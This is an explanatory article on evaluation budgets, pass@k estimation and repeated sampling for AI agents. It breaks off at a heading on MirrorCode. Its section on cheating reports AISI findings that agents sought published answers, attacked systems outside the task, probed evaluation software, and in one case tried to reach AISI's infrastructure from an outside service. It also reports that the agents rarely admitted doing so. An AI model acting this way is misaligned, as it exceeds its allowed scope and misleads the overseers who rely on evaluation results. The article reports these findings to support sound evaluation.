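# Token budgets, repeated sampling and pass@k in capability evaluations of AI agents

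## What an evaluation budget is and how success is counted

A capability evaluation tests what an AI agent can do. The evaluator gives the agent a task, such as fixing a bug in a program or finding a secret string on a deliberately insecure computer, lets it work without help, and checks the result. The evaluation budget limits how much text the model may read and write, how many actions it may take, how long it may run, how much money it may use and how often it may start again. Some limit is necessary because an agent that gets stuck can keep issuing commands indefinitely, and each command costs money. The choice of limit affects the score. A model can fail a task under one budget and solve it under a larger one, and an agent with a 30% chance of success on each try has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries.

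Choosing a budget is especially hard for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because whoever runs the model sets the budget, and the evaluator can only guess what it will be.

### How an agent works through a task

A language model takes in text and produces text, both measured in tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. It becomes an agent when software called a scaffold gives it tools and a memory and runs it in a loop. The scaffold sends the model the task and a description of the tools. The model outputs some reasoning and an action, such as a command to run. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the record and sends the whole record back to the model, which outputs the next action. The loop continues until the agent submits an answer, a verifier such as a test suite confirms success, or the run reaches a limit.

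Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, describe the procedure as two nested loops. The inner loop is the one just described, with a cap of N rounds. If it ends without success, the outer loop clears the agent's memory, resets the task and begins a new attempt, up to k attempts in total. Raising N gives the agent more rounds to build on what it has found, while a higher k lets it start over more times if an attempt begins badly.

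The outer loop works only if the task can be reset. An agent can analyse a program file on its own machine from scratch any number of times, but a login page that locks the account after a few failures is a one-shot target. Wei and colleagues set k to 1 for such targets.

### What each limit cuts off

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models with its own software, Inspect. *Setting Limits*, a chapter in Inspect's documentation, covers most of the limits below. When a run hits one of these limits, it ends early and Inspect scores whatever the agent has produced by then, nearly always as "incorrect".

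The token budget caps the tokens an agent uses over a whole attempt, and its effect depends heavily on which tokens count. The scaffold sends back the full record at every step, so the model rereads its early steps many times. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record. After 100 steps the record is 200,000 tokens long, but the model has processed about 10 million tokens, nearly all of them repeats. A cap of 1 million on all tokens would have stopped this agent at around step 31, while a cap of 1 million on output tokens would not have stopped it. Inspect can count either way, or use a weighted mix in which, for example, an input token counts for a tenth of an output token. So two evaluations that both report a budget of 1 million tokens may have allowed their agents very different numbers of steps. An evaluator can also cap each call to the model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier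 LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study, allowed 16,000 tokens of reasoning per call, alongside a separate budget for the whole attempt.

A step limit counts rounds regardless of their length, so it restricts an agent that works in many small actions more than one that writes a long program in one go. The unit also varies. In Inspect, a turn is one model reply, while a message limit also counts tool outputs, so a limit of 30 messages may allow only about 15 actions.

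The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at one call, is a property of the model, but the scaffold determines what happens when the record exceeds it. If the scaffold does not handle this, the window acts as a hidden step limit, as Wei and colleagues observed when they raised N. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the scaffold replaces the earlier part of the record with a summary. McFadyen and colleagues triggered compaction whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest window among their models. The run can then continue far beyond the window, but it loses any detail the summary leaves out.

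A wall-clock cap includes time unrelated to the agent's work, such as queuing for an overloaded server. AISI therefore offers a second clock in Inspect that excludes the waiting. Even with that clock, a model on slow hardware gets fewer tokens in the same number of hours than a model on fast hardware. A money cap converts tokens into dollars at the provider's prices, so a price cut gives the agent more tokens under the same cap.

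The remaining two limits concern retries. One is the number of attempts, k, which varies considerably between evaluations. In a comparison by Wei and colleagues, the security benchmark Cybench used 3 attempts, the joint test of OpenAI's o1 by the British and American institutes used 10, and Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 30.

The other is the number of answers the agent can submit within one attempt, while it still remembers everything it has done. Many evaluations accept only one answer, so an agent fails even if it would have noticed its mistake a minute later. McFadyen and colleagues accepted up to 999. In one version of their test, the agent learned only that the software had saved its answer; in the other, it learned whether the answer was right. In both versions, on tasks with a right-or-wrong answer, one correct answer anywhere in the attempt made the attempt a success,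 which is a generous rule. When they counted only the first or only the last answer in the runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most of their benchmarks.

### Inability, or a run cut short

A failed attempt scores zero whether the agent had no workable approach or was two commands from finishing. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator can plot a capability curve, which shows measured success against budget.

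McFadyen and colleagues build the curve from runs with a large budget, since runs with a small budget give no data above their cap. For each attempt, they record the token count at which the agent first reached its best score. The attempt counts as zero below that token count and as its best score from there on. Averaging over all attempts gives the success rate at every budget up to the cap, provided that the agent would have worked the same way under a smaller cap.

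If attempts are still succeeding near the token cap, some of the failed ones would very likely have succeeded with more tokens. The score is then a lower bound on what the model can do, which is the central point of AISI's *More compute, more capability*. One of its examples is The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded no completions for any of them.

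The understatement mostly affects long tasks. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve a task with the time a skilled human needs for it, and found that the two rise roughly in proportion. A one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions, and a week-long task billions. The scatter around this trend is wide, and the data come only from cybersecurity and software. Still, if the trend holds even approximately, a fixed budget gives agents enough tokens for short tasks but cuts them off on long ones, which are usually the focus of dangerous capability assessments.

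A flat curve is weaker evidence of inability than it looks, because a step limit or a timeout can also flatten it, so it helps to know how the failed runs ended. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, about 34% of the attempts by McFadyen and colleagues failed even though the agent was told after each answer whether it was right, and 39% of those failures had used up their 10 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of repairs to real software with a cap of 30 million tokens, a similar share of attempts failed, but only about 1% of the failures had reached the cap. In the rest, the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer, and a second model acting as judge ended the run after three such answers in a row. I would not attribute all of these failures to inability, since the stopping rule is also a limit, but more tokens alone were unlikely to turn them into successes.

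A third explanation for a string of zeros is that the task itself is broken. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a task that asks for a script without saying where to save it, although the tests check only one location. Anthropic says that when agents built on current models fail a task in all of 100 attempts, the cause is more often a fault in the task's wording or grader than a weak agent.

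### Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The natural estimate is the share of successes over many attempts, though according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) papers too often base it on a single run. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. If the agent has the same probability p of success on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

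pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

For k = 1 both equal p. As k grows, the first climbs towards 1 and the second sinks towards 0.

An evaluator never knows p, only that c of n attempts succeeded. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave what has become the standard way to estimate pass@k from such a record:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

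Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. The denominator counts all possible groups of k attempts from the n, and the numerator counts the groups in which every attempt failed. Subtracting the fraction from 1 gives the share of groups with at least one success. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposes pass^k and, by the same reasoning, estimates it as C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups in which every attempt succeeded. The estimate for a whole benchmark is the average of the estimates for its tasks.

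Take an agent that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts at one task.

| Measure | Calculation | Estimate | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 3/10 | 0.30 | Will a single attempt work? |
| pass@5 | 1 − 21/252 | 0.917 | Will at least one of five work? |
| pass@10 | 1 − 0/1 | 1 | Will at least one of ten work? |
| pass^2 | 3/45 | 0.067 | Will two attempts both work? |

Chen and colleagues show that using the observed rate c/n in place of p underestimates pass@k on average. For pass@5, it gives 1 − 0.7^5 = 0.832 instead of the 0.917 obtained by counting. The substitution amounts to drawing five attempts from the pool of ten with replacement, so the same failure can appear several times in one group. Because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, chance fluctuations in c/n raise its average and so lower the average estimate of pass@k.

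For example, suppose an agent solves a task half the time and the evaluator runs it twice. The true pass@2 is 0.75. The evaluator sees no successes in a quarter of tests, one in half of them and two in a quarter. The shortcut gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, which averages to 0.625 over many tests. The formula of Chen and colleagues gives 0, 1 and 1, which averages to 0.75.

An unbiased estimate can still be wrong in a single test. If the agent with 3 successes in 10 really had a success rate of 0.30, its true pass@5 would be 0.832, and the estimate of 0.917 would be too high. Over many repetitions of the ten-attempt test, the estimates would average 0.832, against about 0.76 for the shortcut. A benchmark averages over many tasks, so errors in both directions tend to cancel, but the shortcut's consistent underestimate would remain. The pass@10 of 1 is the least reliable number in the table,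 because the formula can return only 0 or 1 when n equals k. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

All of this assumes that attempts are independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) calculates what happens when they share a hidden condition. Suppose a tool the agent needs is broken on half of all days, and the agent succeeds 60% of the time on good days and never on bad ones, which is again 30% overall. The probability of at least one success in five attempts on the same day is then 0.495, far below the 0.832 for independent attempts, while the probability that two attempts both succeed doubles from 0.09 to 0.18. Attempts are also not independent if the agent or its user revises the instructions after each failure. Wei and colleagues tried this and had to count successes directly because the formula no longer applied.

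A benchmark's average pass@1 is not enough to calculate its pass@k, because how pass@k grows with k depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. Yao and colleagues tested agents on simulated customer service, and GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt and about 25% on all eight attempts. If it had had a 61% chance of success on every task, it would have completed only about 2% on all eight. Evidently the agent got some tasks right nearly every time and others hardly ever.

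### Best-of-k, and which number to use

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of the k attempts succeeds, but a user would still have to find the successful attempt. Best-of-k means making k attempts and keeping the one that some score or checker ranks highest, so its success rate depends on how good that score or checker is.

Chen and colleagues compared ways of choosing among repeated attempts on 164 short programming problems. Their best model solved 37.7% with one attempt per problem. With 100 attempts, choosing the one the model had given the highest average probability per token raised this to 44.5%. Choosing one that passed the problem's unit tests raised it to 77.5%, which is the pass@100 score. A user without the tests therefore could not get most of the gain from repetition. Wei and colleagues point out that in cybersecurity the gap between producing a success and recognizing it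 is usually small, because an intruder who has gained access or extracted the secret knows it at once.

The best sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, can depend on the number of attempts. Chen and colleagues found that for one of their smaller models it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. At the higher temperature each attempt is less likely to succeed, but the attempts vary more, so there is a better chance that at least one of the hundred succeeds. An evaluator who tunes an agent for pass@1 and then reports pass@100 from the same settings will probably understate how well the agent can do with a hundred attempts.

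Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that customers must be able to rely on. *Claw-Eval* (2026) reports both, as an upper and a lower bound on performance, and interprets a wide gap as a sign that the model can do the task but not consistently. For misuse, the relevant metric depends on the target. Someone attacking a copy of a program on their own machine can fail ninety-nine times and lose only computing time, so pass@k measures their chance of success. If the attacker gets only one attempt at a target, only pass@1 is relevant. If a plan needs the agent to succeed at several such targets in a row, its chance of success is closer to pass^k.

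A developer that runs a model on its own servers can limit how fast a customer uses it, watch for suspicious patterns, close accounts or withdraw the model. No one can impose these controls on a downloaded copy. Its user sets the token budget, the number of rounds and the number of attempts, decides how the scaffold handles a full context window, and can rewrite the scaffold or retrain the model between attempts. Wei and colleagues count all of these among an attacker's options. The user is limited only by hardware, money, the length of text the model can handle, and whether the target allows a second try.

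## Repeated attempts at coding tasks: the Large Language Monkeys experiments

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) treats the number of attempts as a budget that a user can raise by factors of ten, and measures the gain from each increase. AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming, had already sampled heavily and was still improving at a million samples per problem. But Brown and colleagues applied one simple procedure to five kinds of task and released their data, which several later studies reuse.

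Large Language Monkeys made 10,000 attempts at each problem in four of its five sets of problems, using two open-weight models from Meta, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The four sets covered school word problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), competitive programming (CodeContests) and theorems to prove in Lean, a formal language whose software checks every step of a proof (MiniF2F). Every attempt at a problem used the same instructions and settings, with no access to earlier attempts, so a model's attempts differed only because of random sampling.

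The fifth set, SWE-bench Lite, is the only one that needs an agent. It has 300 real issues from Python projects on GitHub. Each attempt is a full run of the agent, which has to find the right file and edit it so that the project's unit tests pass. Brown and colleagues used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, in an off-the-shelf scaffold, and made 250 attempts per issue to keep the cost down. The agent resolved 15.9% of the issues with a single attempt and 56% within 250 attempts. The best single-attempt score at the time was 43%, from a system that combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

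The comparison is uneven because the stronger system did not get 250 attempts, but it still matters for assessing open-weight models. An evaluator who ran the DeepSeek agent once per issue would have placed it far behind the leading system, while a user with the test suites and time for repeated attempts could have used it to exceed that system's published score.

The first few attempts were also cheap. At the prices of the time, five attempts at every issue with DeepSeek cost $10.80 in total and resolved 29.6% of the issues. In the same scaffold, one attempt at every issue cost $39 with GPT-4o and resolved 24.0%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and resolved 26.7%. At the same price per attempt, all 250 attempts with DeepSeek would cost about $540. That is roughly 12 cents for each issue resolved in the first five attempts and nearly $7 for each additional issue resolved after that.

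Some of the steepest gains came from very weak models. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of the CodeContests problems in one attempt and 7.1% within 10,000. Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, but no Pythia model solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. Luck may also explain part of the contrast, because many mathematics answers are short numbers that a model can reach through faulty reasoning, while a faulty program rarely passes a set of tests. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct answers to school mathematics problems and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them, but those answers came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, not Pythia.

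### The fitted curve

Brown and colleagues fitted the growth of pass@k with a two-parameter formula:

pass@k ≈ exp(a k^b)

Both a and b are negative when pass@k rises towards 100%. At k = 1 the formula reduces to exp(a), so a sets the single-attempt score, and b determines how quickly the score approaches 100% with more attempts. For example, the curve through the two end points for SWE-bench Lite, 15.9% at one attempt and 56% at 250, has a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. It gives 26.9% at five attempts, while Brown and colleagues observed 29.6%.

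In their own fits, Brown and colleagues used up to 40 points along each curve. Most of the fits follow the data closely, but some do not, most clearly the one for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Lean theorems. Brown and colleagues call the laws less exact than those that relate a model's quality to its training compute. They also noticed that models in the same family have curves of nearly the same shape, shifted sideways when the number of attempts is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Within a family, raising the success rate from one level to another therefore takes roughly the same multiple of attempts for every model.

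### Exponential for each task, a power law for the suite

For a task with success rate p, the chance of k failures in a row is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. But under the fitted formula, once most tasks are solved, the unsolved share shrinks only as a power of k, which is far slower. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) showed how both can be true.

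Suppose the success rates of the tasks in a suite are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A task with success rate p has a (1 − p)^k chance of remaining unsolved after k attempts, which averages 1/(k + 1) across the suite, so 10% of the tasks remain unsolved after nine attempts and 1% after 99. A single task with a success rate of one half has only a 0.2% chance of remaining unsolved after nine attempts. The average falls slowly because, after k attempts, most unsolved tasks have a success rate below about 1/k, and there are always some of these. At large k, the curve in effect measures how many very hard tasks the suite contains.

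Schaeffer and colleagues prove the general version. The suite's average failure rate follows a power law with exponent b (which they write as a positive number) if the density of success rates near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), and, under mild conditions, only if it is. They checked this on the Pythia runs on MATH and on data from repeated attempts to get several models to answer 159 harmful requests. The failure rate on each problem or request fell exponentially, while the averages followed a power law for every model except Llama 3 8B. That model answered every request within the number of attempts allowed, so there was no tail of very hard cases, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

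The effect is easy to see in three suites that all have a pass@1 of 5%.

| Suite | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@45 | pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task at 5% | 5% | 22.6% | 90.1% | 100% |
| Half at 10%, half at 0% | 5% | 20.5% | 49.6% | 50% |
| Half at 9.9%, half at 0.1% | 5% | 20.6% | 51.7% | 81.6% |

After five attempts per task, the agent's solve rates on the suites are similar. After 45, it has solved about 90% of the first suite and half of the second. The second and third are still hard to tell apart, and the difference becomes clear only after hundreds of attempts.

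### Forecasting from a few attempts

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) describes a limit on what an evaluator who runs five or ten attempts per task can infer, from the data alone, about the success rate of a user who makes a thousand. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which expands into powers of p up to p^k. A suite's pass@k therefore depends on the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^k across its tasks. With n attempts per task, an evaluator can estimate only the first n of these averages. Adding tasks makes those estimates more precise but gives no information about the remaining averages.

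With one attempt per task, the evaluator learns only the average success rate. If that average is 5%, pass@45 could be anywhere from 5% to 90%. It is 5% if the agent always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, and 90% if every task has the same 5% chance of success. A second attempt per task narrows this range. Both attempts succeed on 0.25% of tasks in the table's first suite and on 0.5% in the second, a difference that would be detectable with enough tasks.

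An agent that fails all 10 attempts at a task could still have a 26% success rate on it, since an agent with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. After 250 straight failures, the same reasoning puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 1.2%.

Extrapolating further requires an assumption about how difficulty varies across tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues choose a family of distributions, fit it to the observed success counts, including the share of tasks with no successes, and calculate pass@k from the fitted distribution. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this method had about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a line to the pass@k curve. Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, also assume a family of distributions, but they choose adaptively which problems to sample further. They use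 between 1 and 100 samples per problem to predict pass@k for k up to about 1,000, and compare the predictions with 10,000 held-back samples. This is the right kind of test, but a good result on one benchmark does not guarantee that the hardest tasks in another follow the same distribution. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* objects to both methods on these grounds, since the missing averages come from the fitted family and the data cannot confirm them.

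Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the SWE-bench Lite runs in *More Bang for the Buck* and estimated that the share of issues left unsolved after k attempts falls in proportion to k^−0.12. At that rate, halving the unsolved share takes about 320 times as many attempts. Extrapolating from the 44% of issues still unsolved after 250 attempts gives a pass@10,000 of about 72%, compared with 76% from the exponential formula with the values given earlier. The two forecasts are close partly because both formulas tend to 100% as k grows. But 250 attempts per issue are too few to rule out the possibility that the agent has no chance of solving a third of the issues, in which case pass@k would never exceed 67%.

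### Many tasks and one budget

Meir and colleagues mainly asked how to solve as many tasks as possible with a fixed total number of attempts. A user who works on each task until it is solved will eventually reach one that the agent almost never solves, and use up the remaining attempts on it. Their alternative, Reset-and-Discard, makes one attempt at every task, discards the solved ones, and repeats with the rest. Each failure is evidence that a task is hard, so the next attempt is better used on a task with fewer failures. They prove that no other way of allocating independent attempts solves more tasks on average.

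They simulated both policies on the runs of Brown and colleagues, leaving out 34 issues with unreliable tests. Resolving 5% of the issues took 3,340 attempts on average when working on each issue until it was solved, and 95 with Reset-and-Discard. Resolving 25% took 16,165 and 922 attempts, respectively. Over the range they tested, Reset-and-Discard reduced the number of attempts by a factor of 17 to 36.

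Those factors depend heavily on the weakness of the rival policy. An ordinary rule that allows up to four attempts per task and stops at the first success uses as many attempts as four rounds of Reset-and-Discard and solves as many tasks on average. The practical advantage of Reset-and-Discard over such a rule is that nobody has to choose the cap in advance. Someone searching a thousand programs for a flaw in any of them can skip the hard ones, so even a small success rate per program can be enough, but someone who needs to get into one particular system gains nothing from the method, because it leaves pass@k for that system unchanged.

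### When the user cannot recognise a success

The 56% on SWE-bench Lite depends on having each project's tests to pick out the attempt that worked. Brown and colleagues also tested three ways of choosing an answer to mathematics problems without such a check: the most common answer, the answer rated highest by a reward model (a model trained to score responses), and a vote weighted by those scores. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, pass@k rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000, while the best selection method improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%. A vote cannot benefit from a correct answer that turns up once in a thousand samples, and the reward model did not reliably find it either.

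Better selection can recover much of the loss on some tasks. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) define the generation-verification gap as pass@k minus the success rate after selection. They combined 33 reward models and language-model judges, weighted each by its estimated accuracy, and used this ensemble to choose among 100 answers from Llama 3.3 70B to each question. On average across four sets of mathematics and knowledge questions, the first answer was right 68.4% of the time, the most common answer 72.2%, and the ensemble's choice 87.7%. At least one of the 100 answers was right 91.9% of the time.

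The ensemble recovered about four fifths of the gain available from repeated sampling, while majority voting recovered about one sixth. Some of that available gain did not reflect skill, since random guessing will also hit the right option of a multiple-choice question somewhere in a hundred tries. All four sets require only a short final answer, and judging a long agent run that has changed files and systems may be much harder.

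### How false successes accumulate

A verifier can reject a correct solution or accept an incorrect one. Wrongful rejections lower the chance of success on each attempt, but further attempts can usually make up for that. They can't make up for a wrongful acceptance, because it ends the search with a wrong result. CodeContests has many wrongful rejections. For 35 of the 122 problems with a Python reference solution, the tests rejected at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct.

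Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct and accepted, and f the chance that it is wrong and accepted. A user who keeps trying until the verifier accepts an attempt ends up with a correct result with probability p/(p + f), however large the budget. If f is 1%, this probability is 83% for a task on which p is 5%, and 33% for a task on which p is 0.5%. If the agent cannot do the task and f is still 1%, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, over 50 attempts, and about 92% over 250.

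Checker errors also complicate the power law. In the third suite of the table, half the tasks had a success rate of 0.1%, and they raised pass@1,000 from 50% to 82%. A checker that wrongly accepts one attempt in a thousand on impossible tasks would produce almost the same curve. The slow climb at large k is therefore the part most vulnerable to checker errors, and it needs manual review before anyone treats it as evidence of capability.

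One GSM8K problem in the experiments of Brown and colleagues has a wrong reference answer. Llama-3-70B-Instruct never produced that answer in 10,000 attempts, but the weaker 8B model did, so its wrong answers counted as successes. On SWE-bench Lite, 34 issues had tests that could pass the same code on one run and fail it on another. Brown and colleagues ran those tests 11 times for each solution and used the majority outcome, and their results were similar when they excluded these issues. These steps address inconsistent tests, but not tests that consistently pass a wrong repair.

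Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this problem by running programs that had passed the standard tests of two benchmarks against much more extensive tests. The benchmarks were HumanEval, the 164 programming problems of Chen and colleagues, and MBPP, a similar set. Models that did worse on a single attempt had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the standard tests. For several models, this share was so large that, even with unlimited attempts, the programs that passed would be correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o. The researchers examined ten of the wrong programs and found faulty logic, unhandled special cases and code too slow for large inputs. One program converted decimals to whole numbers and still passed because the standard tests contained only whole numbers.

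They also asked how many attempts are worth making if a false success does harm. When the harm was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best number was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing cost nothing. This is again because the problems vary in difficulty. The easy ones are solved within a few attempts, and an accepted program is more likely to be wrong on the hard ones that remain. The best number varies by model, and when the harm was small, it was much higher for some of them.

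Meir and colleagues found the same ceiling when they simulated noisy verifiers. They used 500 multiple-choice questions and a verifier that accepted a quarter of wrong answers and rejected 5% of right ones. The share of questions actually solved reached 63.1% with a budget of three attempts per question and was the same with a budget of five. With a perfect verifier, it reached 87.0%.

How much of this applies to cyberattacks depends on the goal. For a break-in, where success is usually obvious at once, f is close to zero. f is higher when the agent reports a suspected flaw in a program and someone has to confirm that the flaw is real and usable. A user with a thousand such reports, ten of them correct, also has to sort through them.

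### Cheating in cyber evaluations

An agent can also pass a test by bypassing the intended task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reported on this in its own cyber tests, where the agent has to find a secret string, the flag, inside a simulated network or program. Checking the flag is normally an excellent way to verify success, since nobody guesses one by chance, but it shows only that the agent obtained the string, not how. AISI counts it as cheating when the agent gets the flag, or tries to, through an action that is outside the task's scope or against the rules. Common examples were searching the internet for a published solution, attacking systems other than the target and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

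All five models in the analysis attempted to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. The Decoder, in *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, lists the rates from AISI's chart, which range from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. AISI used a language model to check the record of each run for attempts, and treats the rates as lower bounds because the model may have missed some. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often.

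These are rates of attempted cheating, not estimates of f. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated its published scores. But the rates are high enough to matter when a task is run repeatedly. If they applied equally to every task and runs were independent, the chance of at least one cheating attempt in ten runs of a task would be between 56% and 78%. If one in ten cheating attempts worked and escaped notice, f would be around 1% per run, the rate that gave a 39% chance of a false success over 50 runs.

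The danger is greatest on impossible tasks. AISI once misconfigured a task so that it had no legitimate solution. The agent kept trying, and wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but AISI says it could have worked against less secure infrastructure. More tokens and more attempts give an agent more chances to try something like this, and any flag it returned on a broken task would be a false success.

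Asking the agent afterwards whether it cheated is unreliable, because the models did not consistently admit to what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't help either. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 had produced no reasoning for the action in 87% of its cheating cases. The remaining option is to read the record of what the agent did. Because one success is enough for a task to count as solved under pass@k, the runs to read first are the lone successes on tasks that the agent otherwise always failed.

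An evaluator who finds that an agent used a forbidden shortcut must decide how to score the run. Scoring it as a failure may understate the agent's ability, since the agent might have found a legitimate solution without the shortcut. It is cleaner to close the shortcut and run the task again. The shortcut itself may also be informative. Copying a solution from the internet would not help an attacker whose target has no published solution. Breaking into the machine that hosts the test does take offensive skill, though a flag obtained that way is no evidence that the agent could have solved the task as set.

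## Time and money caps: RE-Bench, MirrorCode and the Erdős problems

Brown and colleagues varied only the number of attempts. When the budget is set in hours or dollars, the evaluator also has to decide how to divide it, because eight hours can go into one long attempt or sixteen half-hour ones. In 2024, short attempts were often the better use of the time. That has changed, and showing this required benchmarks with caps far above the usual ones.

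### RE-Bench: equal hours for people and agents

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do without human help, released RE-Bench in 2024. In each of its seven machine-learning research tasks, the agent runs experiments and improves code to get the best result it can. Results are scored rather than marked pass or fail, so METR could compare people and agents after any given number of hours.

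METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) compares an agent running DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, with 61 human experts. The experts made 71 eight-hour runs, aiming for a good score after two hours and the best possible score after eight. No run was longer, so METR used the better of two experts' results as the human score for 16 hours and the best of four for 32 hours. It split the agent's budget into half-hour runs and kept the best score, so the agent's one-hour result was the better of two runs and its eight-hour result was the best of sixteen.

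Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, compares the best AI systems of 2024 with human experts on RE-Bench. The AI systems scored four times as high as the experts with two hours, but half as high with 32 hours. At eight hours, DeepSeek-V3, which was not among the best systems, matched an expert at the 24th percentile.

A simple calculation shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose a half-hour run has a 10% chance of finding a good approach. The chance that at least one run finds one is 34% with four runs (two hours), 81% with sixteen (eight hours) and 99.9% with 64 (32 hours). Most of the gain comes in the first eight hours, and restarting can't produce anything that takes longer than half an hour to build. A person who finds a good approach early can spend the remaining hours improving it. METR's 32-hour human score doesn't fully reflect this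 advantage because it is the best result from four experts who worked separately, though taking the best of four also favours the most skilled expert.

Short runs nevertheless suited the agents of the time, which made poor use of long ones. METR saw DeepSeek-V3 repeat a failing action many times, invent output for commands that had returned none, and misread its own scores because it could not compare decimal numbers. Mistakes like these stay in the agent's context until a restart clears them. With enough restarts, a weaker model could also match a stronger one. DeepSeek-V3 needed 16 hours, split into 32 runs, to score about as well as OpenAI's o1 did in one hour.

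Keeping the best of many runs is fair only if a high score is evidence of good work. METR left one of the seven tasks out of the DeepSeek test because models often did well on it by happening to pick numbers that scored well. An agent is more likely to do this at least once in 32 runs than in a single run.

### When extra tokens stopped helping

The exact cap hardly matters once a larger budget no longer raises the score. According to METR (2026), evaluators therefore often report the score at the point where it levels off as spending increases. METR did this when it introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which a model succeeds at a stated rate such as 50%.

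METR had reasonable evidence for such plateaus. In June 2025, it ran six open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen eight times each on 131 tasks, with a cap of 8 million tokens per run for two of the models and 2 million for the rest. It then used the same runs to recalculate each model's time horizon at lower caps. Based on a preliminary analysis, METR expected five of the six to gain little from more tokens. It could not tell whether the same was true of the sixth, Qwen2.5-72B, because the model's hosting service was too unreliable for longer runs.

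But none of these models had a 50% time horizon above about half an hour. Under AISI's rough rule that an hour-long task takes an agent millions of tokens, a cap of 2 to 8 million covered nearly everything they could do. METR could conclude from the plateau that its cap was high enough for those models, but could infer little about the cap a better model would need.

The plateau was also for single attempts in one scaffold, which METR had spent about a day adapting to each model. joelbkr points out in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that a single attempt typically levels off over time, but a scaffold could spend the same budget on many shorter attempts and keep improving.

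*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, makes the general case for plateaus. It plots benchmark scores against tokens used and finds that each additional token brings a smaller gain, until performance levels off. The shrinking gain is hard to dispute, but it is compatible with scores that keep rising. If every tenfold increase in tokens adds ten percentage points, the step from 10 to 100 million adds as much as the step from 1 to 10 million, but takes ten times as many additional tokens. The disagreement is over where the curve flattens, and that point has moved as models have improved.

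According to AISI, earlier models gained little from larger budgets because they lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long stretches. Since November 2025, larger budgets have helped the leading models on cyber tasks, but they still add little on some other kinds of work. On HealthBench, a set of healthcare tasks, AISI found that every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suspects that extra tokens achieve little where an agent cannot check its own answers.

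### MirrorCode: rebuilding whole programs

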